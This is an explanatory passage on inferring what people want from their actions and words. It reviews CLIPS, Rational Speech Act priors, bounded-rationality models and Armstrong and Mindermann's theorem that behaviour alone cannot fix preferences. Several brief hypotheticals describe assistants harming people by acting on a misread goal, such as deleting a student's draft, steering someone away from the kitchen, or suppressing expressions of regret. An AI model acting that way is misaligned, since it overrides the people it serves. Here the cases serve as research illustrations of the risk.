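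### The tests of CLIPS

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the maze and 25 for the household. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the principal's words or only the principal's actions. For the maze, they also asked 100 people to say which gems the human might want and how the robot should help. Each person answered 15 problems.

| Average probability given to the true goal | Maze | Household |
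|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | not tested |
| Equal guess | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

No method could reach 1, because in some problems the evidence fitted several goals equally well. In the maze, CLIPS's probabilities correlated with the human raters' average judgments at 0.93, compared with 0.74 for words alone and 0.15 for actions alone. A typical rater's answers correlated with the average at 0.85. To get the human to the gem, the assistant that used only words needed plans 26% longer than CLIPS's, and the one that used only actions needed plans 68% longer.

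The actions-only version did poorly in the main test partly because every version stopped updating its beliefs after the principal's last instruction. When the researchers let it keep updating as the principal moved, the share of correct keys and doors among those it chose in the maze rose from 0.43 to 0.88. CLIPS scored 1.00 under the same conditions. In the household, plans were slightly shorter on average with the continually updating actions-only version than with CLIPS, because in one problem CLIPS and the simulated principal got stuck reacting to each other.

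The researchers also tested GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images. It gave the true gem an average probability of 0.29, hardly better than guessing, and its answers had a correlation of 0.10 with the raters'. It often misread the picture, naming objects that weren't there and failing to identify which gems were behind which doors, though its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise fairly coherent. These results are not a guide to how current models would perform.

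### What the tests took for granted

The comparisons tested different ways of using the evidence while keeping most of the assumptions behind the inference fixed. They support the claims that words and actions together identify a goal better than either does alone, and that human observers draw much the same conclusions.

Every problem had the principal's true goal on its list, so the tests never included a principal like the one who only wants to let in air. The lists were short partly because CLIPS checks every combination of goal, plan and command, which becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows. All versions started from a uniform prior, so the comparisons don't show whether another prior would have worked better or whether a uniform one is neutral (see "Whose goals the prior treats as likely"). The researchers wrote the problems themselves, so an answer counted as correct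 if it matched the goal they had in mind when they chose the principal's actions and words.

CLIPS also assumes that the principal is cooperative and plans for both parties. Human raters interpreted the instructions much as CLIPS did, which gives this assumption some indirect support. The measurements of how much the assistant helped give weaker support because the principal was simulated. It was a program that followed a joint plan to the true goal and finished alone only if the assistant seemed to be acting at random, and two programs that plan in similar ways ought to cooperate well. Real principals may forget to mention a key, or have no plan for the assistant until it asks.

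CLIPS infers β from the principal's actions, starting from a Gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers. In the two-goal example above, suppose an observer thinks β = 0.2 and β = 1 are equally likely and gives each goal a prior of 0.5. After two steps left, the probability of goal A is 0.87 and the probability that β = 1 has risen to 0.60. After one step left and one step right, the goals are still equally likely and the probability that β = 1 has fallen to 0.30. The observer may then be right that the person is unreliable, or may have mistaken someone with a third goal for an unreliable person, as the model with one fixed goal did in the 2009 experiments.

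The tests of CLIPS did not compare different Gamma priors. For the household domain, its designers chose one "to match the less optimal actions taken in that domain", so they fitted it to behaviour in their own test problems. With a new principal, a designer would have to choose the prior before seeing how that person behaves.

The rationality assumption caused a visible failure in one maze problem. The human moved inefficiently toward the gem they wanted, so CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and confidently did the wrong thing. The variant that picked a goal at random sometimes picked the right one and helped. One failure in 30 problems gives little idea of how large such errors can become. The section "How far a wrong rationality model distorts the inferred goal" discusses theorems on that question.

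## The view that the assumptions are empirical and data can correct them

When CLIPS misread the person who took an inefficient route to a gem, its designers could recognise the failure because they knew which gem the person wanted. They also knew that it happened because the person planned less well than the model assumed. Supporters of the empirical view think that every fault in a prior or a rationality model is a factual error like this one. A prior over goals is a hypothesis about how often people want various things, and a rationality model is a hypothesis about what people do when they want something. Researchers can estimate both from data, test them on new behaviour and replace them if they fail. A designer who assumes β = 5 for somebody whose choices fit β = 1 has made a factual error about that person, not a judgement about how the person ought to choose.

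Supporters of this view can admit that designers' values sometimes influence the numbers they choose. If a designer gives burglary a low prior out of disapproval, and burglary turns out to be more common than that, a count of burglaries will show the error and can be used to correct it, whatever the designer's motive was.

### Measuring the prior

The simplest way to measure a prior is to ask people, and Scontras and colleagues describe several methods. Participants can rate how likely each possibility is, and the researcher then rescales the ratings to add up to one. In one study of sentences such as "Robins lay eggs", participants listed categories of their own and estimated how common a feature such as laying eggs was in each. Scontras and colleagues advise researchers who can't measure a prior to show how the model's predictions change under several different ones.

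Measuring the prior separately lets researchers test the rest of the model. If they instead adjusted the prior until the model matched listeners' interpretations, a good match would provide little evidence about the rest of the model. *Wonky worlds* (Degen, Tessler and Goodman, 2015), the source of the marbles experiment described earlier, measured the prior first. Sixty participants estimated how many objects were affected in events like the one with the marbles, with 90 events covered in total. Two further groups of 120 then read what a witness had said about the same events and judged how many objects were affected.

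After a sentence with "some", participants' answers depended much less on the prior than the standard RSA model predicted. When the witness said something uninformative, such as "Typical", their answers followed the prior closely, so they hadn't forgotten what they knew about marbles.

In Degen and colleagues' repaired model, a listener who doubts the usual prior shifts toward a uniform one. Suppose a listener puts a prior probability of 0.95 on all 15 marbles sinking and splits the other 0.05 evenly among the remaining outcomes. The speaker can say that all, some or none of them sank, and has a rationality parameter of α = 2. On hearing "some", the standard listener still puts a probability of 0.91 on all of them having sunk. Suppose the listener instead starts with a 0.5 probability that the situation is odd, in which case every number from 0 to 15 is equally likely. Hearing "some" then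 raises the probability of an odd situation to 0.64 and lowers the probability that all the marbles sank to 0.33.

The values α = 2 and 0.5 best fitted participants' answers. With them, the mean squared error in the predicted number of objects fell from 14.53 to 2.15, so the typical error fell from 3.8 objects to 1.5. Some improvement was to be expected, since the researchers had tuned the new model to these answers. In a harder test, another 60 participants rated whether the marbles or other objects were normal. Without further tuning, the model correctly predicted that "some" would make the objects seem oddest when the event was either very unlikely or almost certain beforehand. It predicted the ratings themselves less accurately, with a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

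The repair replaces one fixed prior with two and adds a prior probability that the situation is odd. If the listener in the example starts with a prior of 0.05 that the situation is odd, instead of 0.5, the probability that all the marbles sank stays at 0.83. Supporters of the empirical view can accept this, because how often speakers have something unusual in mind is also a matter of fact, but they need separate data for each layer they add.

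Degen and colleagues left open whether listeners revise their beliefs about the marbles, the event, what the speaker believes or how the speaker uses words. He and Kaiser (2025), in *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, compared models in which listeners revise the prior, lower their estimate of the speaker's rationality, or do both. Contrary to earlier findings, utterances that told the listener little did not always lead to extra inferences, while highly useful ones did. A single odd sentence is therefore weak evidence about which assumption is wrong. Several sentences can be stronger evidence, because a careless speaker will say odd things on many subjects, while hollow marbles affect only what people say about marbles.

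Asking people for probabilities also introduces errors. When a witness said that all the objects were affected, some of Degen and colleagues' participants put all their probability on that outcome, while others always left a little on the next lower outcome. In *What does the crowd believe?*, Franke, Dablander and colleagues took a first step towards comparing methods of asking for probabilities, using a statistical model of people's beliefs about quantities such as the price of a new watch.

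These methods measure people's beliefs, which are the right prior for a model of a human listener. An assistant, however, needs to know how often principals actually want each thing, and participants may be wrong about that. Where principals make the same request many times and later show what they wanted, a designer can count the outcomes instead.

### Measuring how far people think ahead

Data can also expose a bad rationality model. Scontras and colleagues note that a speech model sometimes gives sensible predictions only if α is negative, which would mean that speakers prefer the least useful words. They take this as a sign that something else in the model is wrong. To choose between two models, they recommend comparing the average probability each gives the data across all the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. This penalises a flexible model that fits well at only a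 few settings.

A more specific weakness of the Boltzmann rule is that it ignores how hard the better option is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) set out to correct this in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. For example, someone in a maze may prefer an orange star to a blue one. They go to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settle for the blue star when finding the route means looking many moves ahead, even though the orange one is no further away. An observer using the Boltzmann rule can't explain this difference, but one who knows that the person looks only a few moves ahead can explain it, and could help by pointing out the first turning.

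Jacob and colleagues replace β with a budget, the number of thinking steps a person takes before acting. The method needs a thinking procedure that can stop after any step and still give an answer. For each possible budget, they run the procedure that far and calculate how probable the observed action would be. They average over budgets, and search for the goals and the distribution of budgets that make all the observed behaviour most probable. Trying every budget takes little extra computation because running the procedure to the largest budget also produces the answers for the smaller ones.

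They tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | What the budget counts | Correct with budgets | Correct with the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze routes | Moves looked ahead | 44% | 20% |
| Reference games, grouped by players' skill | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Reference games, grouped by difficulty | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 82.7% | 83.5% |
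| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Steps of searching through possible moves | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The comparison model used the Boltzmann rule in the mazes and reference games. In chess, it was an existing model that varies how much players rely on first instincts instead of search.

The large gain in the mazes came from simulated agents that Jacob and colleagues had built to follow the budget model, so it shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. The method recovered the agents' thinking budgets almost perfectly, and the researchers suggest that the remaining errors came from misjudging how much the agents valued each exit. The agents also chose partly at random, so no model could have predicted every move. Even under these ideal conditions, the agents' budgets were easier to recover than their goals.

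The other two tasks used records of human players. In the reference games, the models had to identify which of three colours a speaker had described to a listener. A literal listener was already right 83.3% of the time, so the task could hardly distinguish between the models. In chess, the models predicted a player's next move, and the gain was less than half a percentage point.

The budgets themselves are better evidence for the empirical view. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. In the reference games, the least successful pairs looked like purely literal speakers, and more successful ones like a mixture of literal and pragmatic speakers. Jacob and colleagues did not give the model information about which groups were stronger or had more time, so the budgets seem to measure something real about how much people think. However,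 the chess result assumes that every player wanted to win, so a parent who was losing to a child on purpose would appear to be a shallow thinker.

Human listeners may also adjust their rationality model to the speaker. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, cite an experiment in which participants interpreted prices and times as more exact when a "nerdy" character mentioned them.

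### A model of forgetful users

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) extends the approach to memory limits by modeling people who act sensibly on beliefs that a poor memory has distorted. For example, someone looking for a lost phone may check several unlikely places because they've forgotten where they last used it.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model with simulated users in a T-shaped maze. The user starts in a hallway, with a room below and two exits at the top. An object in the room, such as a ball, shows which exit is correct. At each step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. The user works out what is likely from the remaining sightings and chooses a move, taking their own forgetfulness into account.

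At θ = 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the right exit. At 0.4, the user looks several times before leaving. Looking three times instead of once raises the chance of remembering what they saw for three steps from 22% to 52%. At 0.7, the user sets off, forgets and goes back to check. At 1, looking would be pointless, so the user guesses.

To infer θ, the observer starts with a uniform prior over 11 values from 0 to 1. For each value, a program simulates many possibilities for what the user still remembers, calculates what a user with those memories would believe, and computes how likely that user would be to make the observed move. The observer then raises the probability of the values that make the move more likely. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the observer at first could not tell 0.4 from 0.6, because users with either value often behave alike. Across all runs, the average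 error after 100 steps was 0.0087, and 90% of the initial error was gone by step 45.

The researchers then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen (for a small penalty), or recommend a move (for a larger one). The assistant rarely interrupted users with θ of 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and recommendations to users between 0.4 and 0.8. For users at 0.9 or above, it relied more on recommending moves, since these users would forget a reminder almost at once.

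When two people make the same wrong turn, an assistant of this kind treats them differently, and for a factual reason. However, the test was favourable because the simulated users forgot exactly as the observer assumed, the observer knew how the maze worked, and the assistant knew which exit was correct. Zhu and colleagues therefore inferred the user's limits with the goal already known. They say that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

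### Learning biases without naming them

Budget and memory models both require a researcher to guess which limit matters. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this guess in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An assistant that instead assumed a bias toward immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

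Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a person's way of planning. The network takes a map and a set of rewards, and predicts how the person would move. Once it is trained, the researchers can take the person's actual movements and search for the rewards that would have led to them. The method still assumes that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar situations. It also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

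They tested both versions on simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 squares. Some of these people planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type also had a version that chose by the Boltzmann rule, making 12 types in all. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned the best route for it and calculated how much of the true reward that route would collect. They also measured how well each method predicted a person's moves after the walls had changed:

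| Method | Reward collected, all 12 types | Reward collected, perfect planners | Moves predicted, perfect planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assuming the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
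| Network that learns with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the biases beat assuming the Boltzmann rule by 7 to 10 points on average, but Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because a network plans less accurately than an exact calculation. For people who planned perfectly, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the reward from about 87% to 98%, a larger gain than learning the biases had produced. But the exact planner collected only 8.7% for people whose only fault was Boltzmann noise. The networks date from 2019, so the loss from using one may be smaller today. The amount of data is a more lasting obstacle, because the network that learned from tasks with known rewards needed 7,000 of them, far more than most principals could provide.

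### From predicting behaviour to knowing the goal

The last two rows of the table count against the simplest form of the empirical view, that a model has correctly inferred what a person wants if it predicts their new behaviour well. The network with no near-optimal start predicted moves best for all 12 types on unseen maps, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The exact planner predicted moves worst but, for perfect planners, recovered the rewards best. Its prediction score was low partly because several moves were equally good on some squares, so it could infer the right destination and still predict the wrong next move.

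A model can predict well with the wrong goals because a wrong assumption about how people choose can cancel the error. Suppose somebody always heads for the kitchen. One model gives the kitchen a value of 10 and assumes that people seek high values. Another gives it −10 and assumes that people seek low values. Both predict every step correctly, but an assistant that tried to maximize the second model's values would keep the person out of the kitchen. Testing on new maps doesn't show which model is right, since both predict the same route there too. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this result, which the next section explains.

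The "goal" part of a model can be read as what a person wants only if it agrees with something known about the person's goals from another source. Shah and colleagues could tell that one network's rewards were worthless only because they had set the true rewards themselves.

Supporters of the empirical view have a good answer, which is to calibrate the model on tasks where the goal is known. The researcher first finds the rule linking situations and goals to behaviour that explains what people do in these tasks, then keeps that rule fixed and uses it to infer their goal in a new situation. In the student's case, a friend could offer money for finishing several small pieces of work on time. If the student wants the money and still finishes late, the fault lies in the student's planning, and an assistant should attribute the missed deadline to planning too. Calibration also rules out the model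 with the reversed values, because a person known to want the kitchen walks towards it.

Researchers already have some measurements of this kind. In reference games, the experimenter decides which object the speaker has to describe, so the speakers' choices in Sikos and colleagues' study could yield an α between 3 and 4 without anyone having to decide how people ought to speak.

To carry the result over, the researcher must assume that people follow the same D whether or not the goal is known. Shah and colleagues call their version of this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different kinds of task. Suppose, in the two-key example, that people fetching keys for an experimenter don't much care which path they take, and a designer measures β = 1. On their own errands they take more care, and β is 5. If the prior for the shed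 is 20% and somebody on their own errand takes the shed path, an assistant calibrated to β = 1 gives the shed a probability of 40%, when the correct figure is 97%.

Researchers can test this assumption in part by calibrating a model on one task with a known goal and predicting behaviour in another. Each success makes it more reasonable to extend the rule to tasks where the goal is unknown. The evidence will be strongest for requests that resemble the experiments, such as fetching a key or laying a table. It will be much weaker for a principal deciding whether to change careers, because no experimenter can assign that goal and watch people pursue it.

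Calibration also requires that researchers really know the goals they treat as known. A participant told to reach the red gem may mainly want to finish quickly and collect the payment. Shah and colleagues justify using known goals by saying that we have "strong priors about what humans are trying to optimize for", so they rely on a judgment about what people want before they measure how people plan. Supporters can reply that this judgment is factual too. Researchers can pay people for reaching the gem, ask them afterwards what they were trying to do, and see whether they are pleased with the result. Opponents answer that what people do for money, what they report and how pleased they look are all further behaviour, which researchers need another rationality model to interpret.

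## The view that behaviour alone cannot supply the assumptions

Opponents of the empirical view reply that every test of a rationality model needs another rationality model, and they support this with a mathematical argument. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. They prove that even this observer cannot work out what the person wants without an assumption that the behaviour does not supply.

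### Any goal fits any behaviour

A policy specifies the action that a person takes in each possible state. Armstrong and Mindermann model it as the result of applying a planner, p, to a reward function, R. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to find the right pair.

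Armstrong and Mindermann's basic theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy under some planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Because this planner produces the same policy for every reward function, the observed behaviour cannot rule any of them out.

That planner is artificial, but a simple choice shows the same problem. Suppose a host offers a guest some cake, and the guest takes it. At least three explanations fit:

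- The guest wants the cake and chooses well.
- The guest wants to avoid the cake and chooses as badly as possible.
- The guest wants nothing and follows a fixed rule of taking cake when a host offers it.

All three predict the same act. Further observations do not distinguish between them, because an observer can extend each one to fit. If the guest later chooses fruit over cake, the observer can suppose that the contrary guest wants to avoid fruit even more than cake, or that the rule-follower has a rule about fruit too.

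The Boltzmann rule has this ambiguity. Its probabilities depend on the product of β and the value of each option, so reversing the signs of both leaves every probability unchanged. CLIPS, the assistant in the maze of doors and keys, avoids the problem only because its prior restricts β to positive values, which amounts to assuming from the start that principals favour better options.

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards. Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by a positive number, does not change which choices are best. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also discuss an agent whose rewards are all equal. Such an agent may do anything, so no single experiment can rule out equal rewards. These ambiguities arise even when the observer knows the agent chooses optimally, and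 some shrink as the observer watches the agent in more environments. A reversed planner paired with reversed rewards, however, fits the behaviour in every environment, and it gives an assistant the opposite of the right goal.

### The missing likelihood

To apply Bayes' rule to the guest, an observer needs the probability that someone who wants cake would take it. That probability depends on the guest's planner. An observer who does not know the planner has to average over the possibilities:

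P(takes cake | wants cake) = sum over planners of P(takes cake | wants cake, planner) × P(planner)

The likelihood cannot be calculated without the last term, which is a prior over planners. Suppose the observer initially assigns a 50% probability to the guest wanting cake and 50% to the guest wanting to avoid it, and the guest's planner does not depend on which is true. The table shows what the observer concludes under four priors over planners.

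| Chooses best | Chooses worst | Always takes cake | P(takes cake), if guest wants it | P(takes cake), if guest wants to avoid it | Posterior that guest wants cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The posteriors are the same after ten slices of cake as after one, because under each of these planners the guest does the same thing every time. In the earlier example of someone stepping towards A or B, repeated steps soon outweighed a poor prior over goals, but only because the observer had already assumed how the person chooses.

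Some models appear to infer the planner and the goal together. Owain Evans and colleagues built one that used simulated agents' routes to infer their tastes in restaurants and whether they gave in to nearby temptations. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this model considered only six planners, none of which tended to choose badly on purpose. Even with six, some results were a trade-off between two explanations, that the agent's choices were very noisy or that it failed to foresee temptation. Their theorem implies that any such model must restrict its planners somehow, so they do not fault this one for its restriction.

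They also calculated how badly an assistant could do. Suppose values run from −1 to 1 and an assistant must decide whether to bring the guest cake. If cake is worth 1 to the guest and going without is worth −1, an assistant that brings nothing loses 2 compared with the best choice. If the values are reversed, bringing cake loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in both cases. In general, the worst-case loss of any course of action is at least half the largest possible loss. This is because, for any reward function R, the losses under R and −R add up to a fixed total, so they cannot both be below half of it. Watching the guest does not improve this worst case, because the guest's behaviour is compatible with both reward functions.

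This bound is for the worst case, and an assistant whose prior makes contrary guests very rare has a small expected loss. A peer reviewer of the conference version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), wrote that Everitt and colleagues had proved essentially the same result in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the important contribution.

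### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. An observer might hope to do the same here, since a guest who wants to avoid cake and always fails sounds like a needlessly complicated idea. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then describe three pairs that say nothing useful about what a person wants but are very short to write:

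- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The reward function gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward function gives −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

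An assistant that adopted the zero reward function would have no reason to help. If it adopted the reward for following the person's policy, it would aim for them to repeat every mistake, and if it adopted the negative of that reward, it would aim for them to do anything except what they normally do.

Any pair has to generate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of these three consists of that program and a few extra lines. Suppose the policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and each simple addition, such as a minus sign or an instruction to pick the highest number, takes at most 100. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that each of the three pairs then takes at most 1,000,400 bits. They also show that reversing both halves of any pair adds at most 100 bits, so a sensible account of the guest's wants and mistakes is about as simple as its exact opposite.

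The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the three degenerate ones has weaker support. Armstrong and Mindermann consider how far each action falls short of the highest immediate reward available. This shortfall is the same in every state in the degenerate pairs, but it should vary in a complicated way in a sensible pair, because people's mistakes depend on the situation and people also give up immediate rewards for later ones. If writing down the policy and the pattern of shortfalls together takes more than 1,000,500 bits, the sensible pair must take more than 1,000,400, and so is more complex than the other three. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this implication, but they argue only informally that its condition holds, and they acknowledge that a simple way to get from the policy to the pattern would undermine that argument.

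The reviewer initially called this a strong and unjustified assumption, and noted that the allowance for simple additions might have to be large. The authors' explanation persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score, but the size of the allowance still matters. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as another, and a difference of 400 bits would be overwhelming. Two pairs can therefore be "about equally simple" compared with a policy of a million bits and still have very different priors. The theorem does show that the difference depends on the programming language the observer uses, and that observing more behaviour will not correct it.

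Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A measure that also penalises slow programs still favours the zero reward function, because its planner runs about as fast as the policy. The other two degenerate pairs also do well if the planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would not solve the problem, because an observer could balance the complexity by using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it as suggestive but not conclusive about the complexity penalties that machine learning researchers use in practice.

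### Whether the argument would also defeat physics

Critics object that the argument about simplicity would also imply that simplicity cannot guide physicists to the real laws, a conclusion few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws. Somebody could replace the initial conditions with a void and the laws with a single law stating that exactly this history happens. This pair is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the history, just as the degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than the policy.

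The critics also see a gap in the argument that the sensible pair is more complex, because that pair may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people act as they do because they want certain things and plan imperfectly, the shortest program for their policy might apply that imperfect planner to those wants. Each degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair inside its copy of the policy, plus extra lines, so it would be slightly longer. This could hold even if the sensible pair contains extra information about which acts are mistakes, because a short program can contain information that its output lacks.

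Defenders answer that physicists who only want to predict events do not need to separate laws from initial conditions, because either pair of laws and initial conditions predicts the same history. They need the separation to work out what would have happened otherwise, such as whether posting nuclear launch codes online would have led to a launch. Under the degenerate law, history would have gone on unchanged, which is absurd. An assistant always has to answer this kind of counterfactual question. It could imitate the guest using any compatible pair, but to help, it must know what the guest would have done with better judgment.

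There is also more reason to expect a simple division between laws and states in physics than between planner and reward function in a person. The same laws operate on an enormous number of different states, so physicists can see what the laws do with many inputs. An observer sees a person's planner operate on only one reward function, and never sees the reward function itself. Calibration is meant to supply the missing cases, but it depends on knowing the person's goals. A person's brain may also contain nothing that closely corresponds to a reward function, in which case the shortest program for the behaviour would not divide into a reward function and a planner.

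On balance, the critics are right that nobody has shown the sensible pair to be more complex. Defenders note that nobody has found a simple way to identify a person's mistakes from their behaviour, but this is weak evidence, because nobody has found a short program for the behaviour itself either. The objection does not resolve the problem of reversed signs. A physicist can safely use a theory with two cancelling minus signs, but an assistant that reverses a person's wants will work against that person. The objection also leaves the basic theorem intact, since the theorem does not depend on simplicity.

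### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative assumption" for anything that favours one pair over another when both produce the same policy. The easiest way to write one down is as a prior over pairs. The priors over planners in the cake table were normative assumptions.

Their main example is a contestant at a spelling bee who gives a wrong letter, swears, blushes and stares at the floor. To an observer with no assumptions, these are just more actions. The contestant might have misspelled the word on purpose and then faked the shame. An observer who assumes that shame and regret reveal what people want can conclude that the contestant was trying to spell the word correctly.

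The assumption that felt regret reveals real wants is promising, but it is not enough on its own. Suppose somebody receives either a sword or a phone at random, and says they are happy if it is the sword and unhappy if it is the phone. If such remarks reveal real wants, this person prefers the sword. They might still be a contrary planner who wants the sword, also wants to hide this, and fails completely at lying. If they also go to some trouble to get swords, the contrary explanation requires their planning to fail when they speak and succeed when they act. A preference for simplicity now counts against that explanation, because the assumption about regret has already ruled out the version with every sign reversed.

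The assumption also has exceptions. A person who thanks an elderly relative for the phone may just be being polite, and a designer who lists all such exceptions gives up much of the simplicity. The designer could instead ask people when expressions of regret tend to be genuine, and assume their answers are correct. Either way, an assistant that only tried to minimise regret would be dangerous, because it might find ways to stop people from feeling or expressing it.

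People disagree about how many assumptions an assistant would need. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious ones would be enough. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife can make a sandwich or stab themselves in the stomach. If they make the sandwich, an observer can take this as evidence that they prefer it, and so reject the reversed reward function and many others. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the person's reward function by hand.

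Shah and colleagues' experiments on simulated people support the commenter on gross errors. The network that learned from scratch how people plan inferred almost worthless rewards, and the one broad assumption that people plan close to optimally was enough to fix most of this. However, the simulated people met that assumption reasonably well, and the task was to find the best square on a small grid.

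Even after a modeller has chosen a planner, behaviour does not always reveal the goal. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. Psychologists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) that the behaviour of such agents generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them. This ambiguity remains even when the modeller knows that the person discounts in that way.

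A normative assumption can be much shorter than the reward function it picks out. If an agent is a computer program, for example, a short search routine could look for one component that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions, then return the first as the agent's reward function. The routine stays the same length however complicated the rewards are. It would find nothing in a human brain, which is not divided into labelled parts, so the example shows only that short assumptions are possible.

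Observing an agent's reasoning can help identify its goals when its behaviour fits more than one explanation. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house that he could beat only with a pair of tens. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the tens. The two explanations give Alice opposite reward functions, but both predict that she calls. Her reasoning would show which is right, because she would be calculating odds in the first case and studying Bob in the second. But an observer of her brain would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

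In practice, an observer could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she still lets him win, she probably isn't trying to win money. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this test would satisfy most people, and argue that this is because people already make many normative assumptions about one another.

### Whether the missing assumption is a value judgment

The theorem establishes that an observer needs something besides behaviour, but not that this must be a value judgment. The proof does not require the observer to judge which goals are worth serving or to favour some people over others. Of the three meanings of "normative" set out at the start, the closest is a standard of reasoning, because a planner determines which acts serve a person's goal and which are lapses.

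Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". Both arguments deny that premises of one kind can yield conclusions of another kind without a bridging assumption. But inferences from one fact to another can also need such an assumption. Nobody can infer the temperature from a thermometer without assuming something about how thermometers work, and the temperature is still a fact. Similarly, "the guest wants cake" describes the guest and does not imply that the guest ought to have cake. An "ought" enters when a designer decides that an assistant should serve whatever the inferred reward function contains.

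Hume's gap would be a better comparison if there were no fact about what a person wants beyond what they do. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until somebody presses a switch, then presses another button until somebody presses the switch again. Its full program is known, so no hidden fact about it remains to be found, yet at least three accounts of its goals make sense. The switch may force the agent to act against its wishes, free it from a constraint that had kept it from pursuing them, or change what it enjoys. Choosing one account means deciding how to treat the agent. If the same were true of people, the assumption would be a value judgment in a fuller sense, because a designer who is deciding how to treat a person should have that person's good in mind.

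People differ from this agent in ways that may matter. If pain feels bad to a person whatever they do about it, then facts about their experience could settle whether they want to avoid it, even though their behaviour alone could not. The missing assumption would then be factual but hard to check. The theorem leaves open whether the assumption is factual, because that depends on a view about minds that the mathematics does not include.

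### When the evidence is something a person said

An assistant cannot avoid the problem by asking people what they want. A policy covers everything a person does, including speaking, so the theorem applies to a guest who says "I want the cake" as much as to one who reaches for it. To learn from the sentence, the observer needs a model of how speakers choose words. Rational Speech Act models provide one, but they exclude the contrary speaker by assumption, because they allow only true utterances and modellers treat a negative α as a sign of error.

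How much the sentence adds depends on how speech and action are related. In the top row of the cake table, taking the cake was 9.5 times as likely if the guest wanted it. Suppose the same probabilities hold for saying "I want the cake". If the guest's honesty is independent of how they choose, the observer can multiply the two ratios, and the probability that the guest wants cake rises from 0.90 to 0.99. If the guest is contrary either in both speech and choice or in neither, the sentence adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.90. With the evenly balanced priors in the second row, it stays at 0.50 in both cases.

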